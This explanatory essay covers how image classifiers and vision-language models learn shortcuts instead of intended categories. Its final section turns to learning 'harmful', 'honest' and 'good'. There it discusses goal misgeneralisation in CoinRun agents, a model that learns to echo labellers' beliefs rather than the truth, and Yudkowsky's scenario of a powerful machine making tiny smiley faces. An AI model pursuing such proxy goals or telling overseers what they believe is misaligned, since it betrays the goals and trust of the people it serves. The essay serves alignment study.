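Some adversarial pictures may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer had given to such pictures. For most of the pictures, their accuracy was well above chance, though a correct guess doesn't show that they agreed with the label.

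The "riddle" in that title recalls Goodman's question of why "green" supports predictions about new emeralds and "grue" doesn't. Non-robust features make the question harder because they support correct predictions about new photographs. They are still shortcuts if the intended category is "horse", since people don't use that word to mean a faint pixel pattern that can be added to a picture of a dog.

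## Can better examples, or labels for the parts, prevent a wrong category?

In the tagged-horse example, a single untagged horse eliminated every rule that required the tag. Neural networks don't discard rules this way, and a few counterexamples among thousands of ordinary photographs may have little effect on them, so researchers have looked for ways to increase that effect. They have also tried labelling parts, such as a horse's hoofs and mane, to restrict what a network can learn.

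### Average and worst-group accuracy

Much of this work uses the Waterbirds collection, in which most birds appear in front of a matching background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019) made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes and the sea. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The table gives the number of training pictures in each of the four groups.

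| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on average but would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, which is 0% for this classifier.

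With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.0% accuracy on new pictures but only 63.7% on the group it handled worst. The average hardly reflects the problem because it weights each group by its share of the training set, so getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower it by just 1.2 percentage points.

### Making rare examples count

The simplest remedy is to show the network all four groups equally often during training. Each picture of a waterbird on land then comes up about 62 times as often as each picture of a landbird on land. This raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0%. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which keeps shifting weight to the groups with the largest errors.

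Average accuracy fell to 95.1% with equal sampling and 93.5% with group DRO. Some loss is expected, since the background predicts the label in 95% of such pictures. Someone who will only sort pictures like these might reasonably keep relying on the background.

Changing how much each group counts in training also does little once a network has memorised its training pictures, because it then makes almost no errors on them in any group. When Sagawa and colleagues let the network fit every picture, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%. A strong penalty on large network parameters, which prevented a perfect fit, raised this to 84.6%.

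### Learned but outweighed

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. They then tested the networks on birds against land and water, and on birds against plain grey.

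| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, land and water | Worst group, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the bottom row was trained without any pictures of birds on the "wrong" background, and it misclassified most of the pictures in its worst group. But it recognised birds against a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced pictures did.

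The last layer of such a network multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds the results. In a simplified version, a bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a background feature is +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for grey. If the weights are 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. The same bird on grey scores 1 and is correctly classified as a waterbird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores of real networks on Waterbirds are close to a sum of this kind.

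If that is the problem, changing the last layer should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from all four groups. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so giving it much weight wouldn't help the new layer classify the examples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Four years later, *SAGE* (2026), which adds generated pictures to the training set, still includes the 92.9% as a comparison result.

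These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on pictures where the two halves indicated different labels. A new last layer fixed this if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or a truck. When the top digit matched the label only 99% of the time, a new last layer also worked for the cars and trucks. So a network may fail to learn the intended feature properly if the shortcut is both much simpler and never wrong.

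Retraining the last layer also only partly reduced networks' reliance on texture over shape. With a new last layer trained on repainted pictures, an ImageNet network classified by shape 34% of the time, up from 21% but far below the 81% of a network trained entirely on such pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves networks susceptible to shortcuts.

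### When there are no counterexamples

Retraining a model's last layer can't teach it to ignore the background unless some of the training pictures show birds on the wrong background. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) left all 240 such pictures out of training. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training, 27.6% with group DRO and 15.1% with last-layer retraining.

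They then made their own counterexamples. They marked roughly where the bird was in 287 pictures and trained a second network to find the birds in the rest. A program cut the birds out, filled the holes and pasted the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. A classifier trained on the results reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%. Filling the holes with scrambled pixels lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, but cutting too tightly, so that parts of the bird stayed in the background, lowered it much more. Making training pictures more varied doesn't help much if birds and backgrounds still go together. Altering colours and blending pictures together, two common ways to add variety, reduced the accuracy of ordinary training to 15.9%.

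In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted each bird onto many backgrounds and, before training on any Waterbirds labels, trained two networks to give it the same internal description each time. Classifiers that used these descriptions had worst-group accuracies of 91.8% and 92.7%, although their training pictures contained no counterexamples. Without this step, the accuracies were 24.5% and 21.9%. Zaazou and Thomas point out that the method works only if the shortcut is separate from the object. It could stop a classifier from relying on the grass behind a horse, but not on a brown coat if every horse in the training pictures was brown.

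Developers can also remove an artefact, for example by covering the photographer's tag with a grey box, but they have to put the same box on every picture. If only the horse pictures have it, the box predicts "horse" as well as the tag did. Developers may not need to train a new network, since *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that editing a trained one with ten cleaned pictures substantially reduced its reliance on Waterbirds backgrounds.

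### Someone has to notice the shortcut

Most of these methods require someone to know what the shortcut is. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts them by the information they use. Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, while last-layer retraining needs group labels only for a smaller, separate set. A few methods need no group labels.

One way to reduce the labelling is to train a network, find the pictures it gets wrong, and give those more weight when training a second network. Just Train Twice, a method of this kind, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds. But it still used labelled groups to choose its settings, as do virtually all such methods, according to Kirichenko and colleagues.

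Labels that only roughly identify a shortcut may be enough to reduce a network's reliance on it. In a collection of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men, so networks that learn to recognise blond hair tend to rely on the person's sex. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network using group DRO with labels for lipstick instead of sex, along with labels for four irrelevant features such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using labels for sex and 37.8% with ordinary training.

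Nobody knew about the tags in the PASCAL horse pictures for almost a decade. Fixing one shortcut can also leave others in place. If a developer removed all the tags from those pictures, a classifier could still use the wooden hurdles.

### Naming the parts

A different approach is to specify which features a classifier may use. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network predicts named features (the "concepts") of a photograph, such as hoofs, a mane and stripes. A second, usually simpler, classifier then predicts the category from those features alone. If the model calls a horse a zebra because it has mistaken shadows for stripes, a person can spot and correct that error. A photographer's tag isn't on the list of features, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

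In practice, a bottleneck model's second classifier can still pick up information about a tag in the picture through the feature scores. The first network usually scores each feature between 0 and 1 instead of answering yes or no. Suppose it gives "mane" a score of 0.99 when the picture has a tag and 0.90 when a picture of a maned animal has no tag. Both scores correctly indicate a mane, but the second classifier can learn that 0.99 means "horse". Researchers call this leakage. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* that bottleneck models remain prone to it when labels are scarce.

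Leakage reduces training error when the named features don't determine the category. The polo pony with a shaved mane had the same four features as the cow, so a model that used only those features would get one of them wrong. With extra information in the scores, the model could tell them apart. Rounding every score to yes or no prevents this kind of leakage, but makes the pony and the cow indistinguishable again. Developers can add more features, but someone has to label those too.

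The network also has to learn each feature from examples, so it can pick up a shortcut for "mane" just as it can for "horse".

### Right answers, wrong parts

Labelling every feature in every photograph is expensive. Some systems therefore learn only from the final labels and rely on rules that people wrote to connect the features to those labels. Researchers call these systems neuro-symbolic because a neural network recognises the features and a logical program applies the rules to them.

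Suppose the rule is that a horse has hoofs, a mane and no stripes. The rule treats hoofs and manes the same way, so the network can swap them without changing any answer. A network that swapped them would correctly answer "not horse" for a lion, but report that the lion has hoofs and no mane. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such failures, called reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gets the labels right but gives its parts the wrong meanings.

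They give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its "red light" detector also responds to pedestrians, the car still stops whenever it should. But developers might reuse the detectors in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the road. That vehicle could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through a small case with digits. A network sees pictures of the digits 0 to 3 in pairs, and its only labels are the sums. All the training pairs are either a 0 and a 3 or a 1 and a 2, so every sum is 3. Here are three of the ways it could read the digits:

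| Picture shows | Correct reading | 1 and 2 swapped | 0 and 3 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum for 0 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum for 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Eight readings give the right sums if each digit has a different value. The pictures of 0 and 3 can be read as 0 and 3, 3 and 0, 1 and 2, or 2 and 1, and in each case the remaining two values can be assigned to the other two digits in either order. If digits may share a value, there are 16 readings. More training pairs of the same sort can't rule any of them out.

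A new pair can reveal the mistake. If the network swaps 1 and 2, it adds a picture of 1 to a picture of 3 and gets 5 instead of 4. Adding this pair and its correct sum to the training set leaves two of the eight readings, the correct one and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 3, 0 and 1. A picture of 0 paired with a picture of 1 would rule out the wrong one, which gives their sum as 5 instead of 1.

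### When the answers determine the parts

Takemura and colleagues asked when a set of rules leaves only the correct reading. If each part has a different meaning, swapping any two meanings must break a rule, but rules that meet this condition can still allow wrong readings. For example, suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each symbol be one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2. Any swap breaks a rule, yet the symbols could also stand for 1, 2 and 0, or for 2, 0 and 1.

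They proved that deciding whether the correct reading is the only one is coNP-complete. To show that it isn't the only one, someone needs to produce another reading that fits, which a computer can check quickly. Showing that no other reading exists is in general as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case. A computer can try all 3,628,800 arrangements of ten digits, but thirty parts have more than 10³² arrangements. The proof concerns the worst case, so some large problems may still be easy.

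Labels for a few parts can replace such a proof. In the digit example, learning which picture shows a 0 leaves two readings, and then learning which shows a 1 leaves only the correct one. In general, with *r* possible meanings and *N* readings that fit, a learner needs at least log*ᵣ* *N* labels, rounded up. With four digits and eight readings, the minimum is two. The learner never needs more labels than there are parts whose meaning is in doubt.

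These results assume that people have written the rules. If a bottleneck model also learns how to combine its features, the features and the way it combines them can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Takemura and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues that, in this harder case, ruling out every shortcut in which each part has a fixed wrong meaning also rules out the others.

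### How far a few labelled parts help

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested neuro-symbolic systems on pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sums, using only some of the possible pairs. They used the F1 score to measure how well the systems recognised individual digits. F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect system scores 100%. DeepProbLog, a standard system, scored 4%, but 96% when given one labelled picture of each digit.

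The improvement depended on how the system used those ten pictures. Training the network on them first, along with more than 150 altered copies, gave only 55%. The system reached 96% when Andolfi and Giunchiglia made the network classify each picture by its distance from a prototype of each digit, which is the average of the network's internal descriptions of that digit's labelled pictures. An unlabelled picture then has to fit its sum and resemble the labelled examples. They proved that, if pictures of the same digit form a cluster, labelling one picture per digit rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every picture would.

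It also mattered which parts had labels. Three systems scored only 1% to 22% when every 4 and every 9 was labelled but no other digits were. In a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog scored 94% when every shape and colour had a labelled example, 65% when one of them had none, and 42% when two had none.

Galván-López and colleagues got similar results with a method that doesn't need a new training formula for each task. One labelled picture per digit raised accuracy on individual digits to 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method that used no labelled digits. On small sudoku boards with handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 32% to 99%.

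Pictures from real roads were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 dashboard-camera pictures with 21 possible reasons for a driving decision, such as a red light. DeepProbLog's F1 score for recognising the reasons rose from 8% to 16%, but scores varied by about that much between training runs. The same reason to stop can look very different from one street to the next, so a few labelled examples probably cover far less of the variation than they do for handwritten 4s, which look much alike.

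## Do large models trained on far more data still learn the wrong category?

The classifiers in those experiments mostly learned from small collections, each made for one task. Developers now often start with a model already trained on a vast number of pictures and texts from the internet, then give it a category by name or through a few examples. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was an early model of this kind. One of its networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list is closer to its own caption's list than to the lists of other captions. To sort horses from cows without first collecting labelled pictures, a user writes "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the text whose list is closer to the picture's.

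Newer vision-language models, such as recent versions of GPT and Gemini, accept pictures and text in the same prompt, so a user can show one a few labelled pictures and ask about another without training the model further.

More data should help, because the internet has many untagged photos of horses, photos of horses on beaches and in snow, and paintings of horses. Captions help too, because "a horse on a beach" names the animal and the background separately.

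Collecting more data doesn't remove a correlation that runs through all of it. If 95% of the horse photographs on the internet showed grass, a dataset with a thousand times as many of them would still show grass in about 95%. Captions can also create new shortcuts, because they often repeat words that appear in the picture, and a model that reads those words can match more pictures to their captions. If a caption credited the photographer, training would reward a model for reading a tag in the picture with the photographer's name.

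### Shortcuts without labels

In Burgert and colleagues' tests, CLIP performed about as well as people on shuffled pictures, so it largely lacks one weakness of older classifiers.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in models trained without category labels. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays, all from patients without Covid, with 535 newer ones from patients with and without it. PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to detect Covid from those lists.

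The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without Covid, and it got every older X-ray right. But among the newer X-rays, it reported Covid in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. Heatmaps suggested that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays as similar if they had writing on them. These heatmaps came from an extension of relevance propagation and, like the earlier ones, are weak evidence on their own.

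Kauffmann and colleagues' test with trucks is more convincing. They trained a classifier on CLIP's lists to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and it reached 85.0% accuracy. The heatmaps highlighted a logo in the corner of some garbage truck photographs. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%. The classifier was therefore using information about the logo from CLIP's lists, though most of its answers didn't depend on the logo.

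Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learned from pictures alone by giving similar lists of numbers to different crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle of a photograph makes its crops easy to match. In photographs of people with fish, both models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. Classifiers based on them lost 4 and 8 percentage points of accuracy when every test picture contained a person. A classifier trained with labels was generally steadier on these tests, so learning without labels doesn't automatically protect a model from shortcuts.

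These models are several years old. A harder test for newer models is to recognise something that hardly appears in their training data. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, collected photographs of 297 species that biologists had only recently described. A model got one photograph of the new species and three of related species, then had to decide whether further photographs showed the new species. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on photographs that show the species and on those that don't, so guessing gives 50%.

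GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 86% and Gemini 4 Argon 85%. CLIP, judging by overall similarity, scored 72%, and BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of organisms, scored 78%. GPT-6.1 Terra reached 98% when the negative examples came from the same phylum, a very broad group, but only 76% when they came from the same genus, as horses and zebras do. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since three negative examples don't always show which small difference matters.

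### Animals with an extra leg

A model can also recognise an animal correctly and still get its visible features wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 68 mammals and 23 birds, then asked five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many legs each animal had. The models had made no mistakes on unaltered pictures, but they averaged 2.5% accuracy on the five-legged mammals and 1% on the three-legged birds. When they were wrong, they usually gave the normal number of legs.

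A dog with five legs is still a dog, so these answers don't show that the models were wrong about which animals count as dogs. The models seem to have recognised the animal and inferred how many legs it had from the category, much as Lyle's observer sees an apple and expects brown seeds. This inference is useful when the legs are hidden, but in these pictures they were visible.

Newer models do better but still fail often. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as rabbits with four ears and cars with six wheels. They asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, four-option questions about the pictures.

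| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The best model on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 31B, scored 64.6%. The models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the improvement since 2025. The pictures differed from those Vo and colleagues used, so the results can't be compared exactly, but the near-total failure they found is no longer typical. The human scores are majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes but could hardly account for a gap of 48 points.

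When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. If they were simply bad at counting, their errors should be more varied. Missing parts were harder to notice than added ones. Models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22–36% of those with a part added.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the problem. Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the picture triggers the expectation. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted and warning the models that some pictures were altered each raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The models normally answered without a separate reasoning step, but turning reasoning on in four of them added only 3.8 points. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which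 might score higher.

These experiments leave open whether the models failed to detect the extra parts or detected them but still gave the usual answer. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put worked examples in the prompt, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5". They also used pictures with altered colours, shapes, directions and positions. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones.

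The examples didn't change the model's weights, so it must already have been able to detect many of the features it had got wrong. The examples also improved the model's counts on altered animals by 29.4 points, but made those on ordinary animals 6.3 points worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a weak underlying ability to count. The errors on altered animals therefore seem to come partly from failing to detect features, but mostly from failing to use features the model has detected.

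### Two sets of pictures

The puzzles in Mikhail Bongard's 1970 book *Pattern Recognition* are a purer test of learning a new category. Each puzzle has six drawings that follow a rule and six that don't, and the solver has to say what separates them. The drawings in one set might all have smooth outlines, for example, or a narrow horizontal "neck".

The best model in *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024), OpenAI's o1, solved 43 of 100 puzzles. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved 44, and 51 when it also wrote small programs to check its proposed rules. The average person solves 47, so with these programs a model older than the current generation already beat the human average, though not the 63 averaged by the five best people.

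The puzzles have been public for decades, so a model may have memorised the answers. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the positive and negative sets, and accuracy hardly changed. This is a weak check, because the researchers had given the models the rule for sorting the drawings. *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports results on a separate version of the puzzles that used new photographs instead of drawings. People solved 65% on average, and the lowest-scoring person solved more than all the models combined.

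Ogata and colleagues report newer scores on a similar task that uses generated creatures varying in shape, texture and pattern. The model sees one positive example and a few negative ones, then sorts new pictures. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 71% and Gemini 4 Argon 75%. When the researchers told the models which three kinds of feature to consider, and that a single feature defined the category, the scores rose to 89% and 90%.

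The lower scores don't necessarily show poor generalisation. Suppose the positive example is a scaly, striced creature shaped like a cat, and the negative example has the same scales and stripes but is shaped like a dog. The rule must include shape, but if rules can combine features, four still fit: cat-shaped, cat-shaped and scaly, cat-shaped and striped, or all three together. A smooth, plain cat belongs to the category only under the first rule, so a model could lose marks for rejecting it without having contradicted any example. The hint supplies the missing inductive bias, so errors made with the hint are better evidence of a real weakness.

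Some of the negative examples differed from the positive one in a single feature, like Winston's near misses. Others each ruled out only one feature, so the model had to combine several of them. Gemma 4 31B scored 71% with the near misses and 62% with the second kind, while Gemini 4 Argon scored about 90% with both. Trouble combining negative examples is therefore another weakness that the best models hardly show on this task.

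To test reasoning separately from vision in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Ogata and colleagues replaced the pictures with written lists of features. Either the model or the researchers, who knew the correct features, wrote the lists.

| Model | Model's own list | Correct list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 71% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72% | 85% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 68% | 96% |

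All three scored 100% when they were also given the correct rule. InternVL's main problem was visual perception, since it could usually find the rule once it had an accurate description. Qwen still made many mistakes with a perfect description, so it mainly had trouble working out the category.

A model can sort examples well without finding the rule. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), a player builds scenes from coloured blocks, predicts whether each scene follows a hidden rule, such as "an odd number of pieces", and eventually states the rule. A system using Qwen3.8 got 80.7% of its predictions right but won only 15.7% of its games. People got 53.9% of their predictions right and won 73.3% of their games, although they played only six of the 28 games.

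People's low prediction score may be a good sign. A player who follows Mitchell's advice chooses scenes that half the remaining rules accept, and so should expect to predict only about half the labels correctly. Building obvious scenes would raise the score, but the player would learn less from them.

### Right grids, wrong rules

ConceptARC tests a different kind of generalisation, in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to apply the same change to a new grid. The tasks include no negative examples. They are grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

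Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When o3 got the grids as text, with numbers for colours, it solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. But when o3 could also run programs, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or unintended. For people the figure was about 7%, though the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the human rules.

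In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers were arbitrary and, much like the photographer's tag, helped to fit the examples but were irrelevant to what the model was meant to learn.

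When the tasks were shown as pictures instead of text, o3's score fell to 6%, or 29% when it could run programs to analyse the pictures. With those programs, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks, so on some tasks it found the right generalisation but failed to produce the correct grid. The models often misjudged even the size of a grid, which is a visual error.

Later models have done better on puzzles presented as text grids. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, reports that GPT-5.2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro passed the average human score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

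Models still have trouble with pictures even when there is no new category to learn. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models 85 visual questions, many of which required scanning a picture carefully. GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that the nine best models scored 83–97% for reliability on text-only questions and 64–89% on questions with images. The difference between text and image scores was 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

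The newest ConceptARC results avoid this problem by using only text. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids, and tests only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, while the older Qwen3-32B got 10.5%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on tasks about the centre of a grid, but only 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting.

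Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%. Some of its rules must have worked for certain grids and not others. Mistakes in applying a correct rule probably account for part of the difference too. A model that had the right rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would solve all ten only about 60% of the time.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, with about 18 million weights, from scratch on these tasks. With three examples of each task, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten grids in 58% of the tasks, beating every large model in the study, though the large models had only three examples to work from. The small network's improvement suggests that it had learned many of its wrong rules only because too few examples contradicted them.

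## What happens when the category is harmful, honest or good?

A developer who wants a language model to refuse harmful requests can show it thousands of requests labelled "harmful" or "harmless". But harmful things have far less in common than horses do. A poisonous recipe, a cruel remark and a program with a hidden security flaw don't look alike, and they have no shared ancestry or biology that would let a learner infer one from another. People group them by what they can do to someone.

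The same thing can also be harmful in one situation and useful in another. A program with a security flaw is harmful if a customer installs it without knowing about the flaw, and useful if a teacher asked for it to show students what to avoid. A learner that sees only the program can't tell whether it is harmful or useful.

People who try to teach a model honesty by labelling its answers as true or false can only go by what they believe. A model that learned to say whatever the labellers believe would fit every label, including the mistaken ones, so it would score at least as well as a model that learned to tell the truth.

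Some of the cases that matter most may be unlike any example the learner has seen. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive artificially. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine what to do about her. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations her case raises wouldn't affect how anyone labelled the pictures.

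### Pictures of smiles

Yudkowsky was criticising a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made in 2001. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they had learned as the built-in values of much more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky's argument against this has four steps:

1. Any set of examples fits more than one category. Suppose the positive examples are photographs of smiles, and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The category "smiling people" fits them, but so does a wider one that also includes tiny smiley faces built out of molecules.
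2. Which category the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, because the examples fit both.
3. The right category depends on what people want. They exclude the tiny faces because of their own values, usually without noticing that they have made a judgment, so they underestimate how much the machine has to learn.
4. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. A powerful one can make things that nobody ever labelled, including the tiny faces.

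The first two steps also apply to horses, but the third is more specific to categories that serve human purposes. For example, Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. The fourth step is why he thought the mistake would be dangerous. A horse classifier only sorts the pictures it gets, whereas a machine that values smiles will try to produce more of them in whatever way is easiest.

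He also objected that even a machine that recognised smiles perfectly might force people's faces into permanent ones. This is a reason not to choose smiles as the goal.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they made the machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet too stupid to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face, which he said even simple neural networks could learn to do. In an email the same year, he added that Yudkowsky had shown only that some primitive systems fail, not that learning from examples has a general problem.

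Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether both belong to a category. Anyone who knows horses can tell an Arabian from a Shire and still call both horses. This answers the charge of contradiction, since a more intelligent machine would notice the difference between the faces but might still not know which label people wanted. Hibbard is right, though, that a few tiny faces labelled "not happy" could correct this particular mistake. The disagreement is about cases that nobody thinks to label, and neither of them had much evidence about those. Yudkowsky's main example was a story about a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days, and he said it might not be true.

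### Models that have read about people

Language models can learn what "good" means from a vast amount of human writing rather than a few photographs. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that these models have made part of the problem much easier. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and would presumably have said that a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces isn't a happy one. It also generally did what users meant, even when they had worded a request badly. Barnett concludes that people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's.

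Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues never thought a very intelligent machine would fail to understand human values. They mainly worried that it wouldn't care about those values. But Barnett says they also expected the values to be hard to specify, and he thinks GPT-4 was evidence against that. His argument seems strong on this point, because human writing appears to give a model a bias much closer to people's own than Yudkowsky's example suggests. But a model trained on examples of good behaviour may still not act on the category its developers had in mind, even if it can describe that category when asked.

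The learned category may not need to match the human one exactly. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith compares AI motivations with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even if they don't sort pictures quite as people do. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on an inexact match in machines more intelligent than people.

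### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and gets a reward for some results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It got a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a series of moves, but in training the coin was always at the far right.

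The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had happened together in every training level, and the agent had learned to reach the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

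The agent can score well despite the mistake, because the coin is often on its route. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.1% of the levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage might come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to use keys to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When there were more than enough keys, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though only opening chests earned a reward.

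A third agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if the developers meant "line" rather than "yellow", and nothing in the training levels indicates which they meant.

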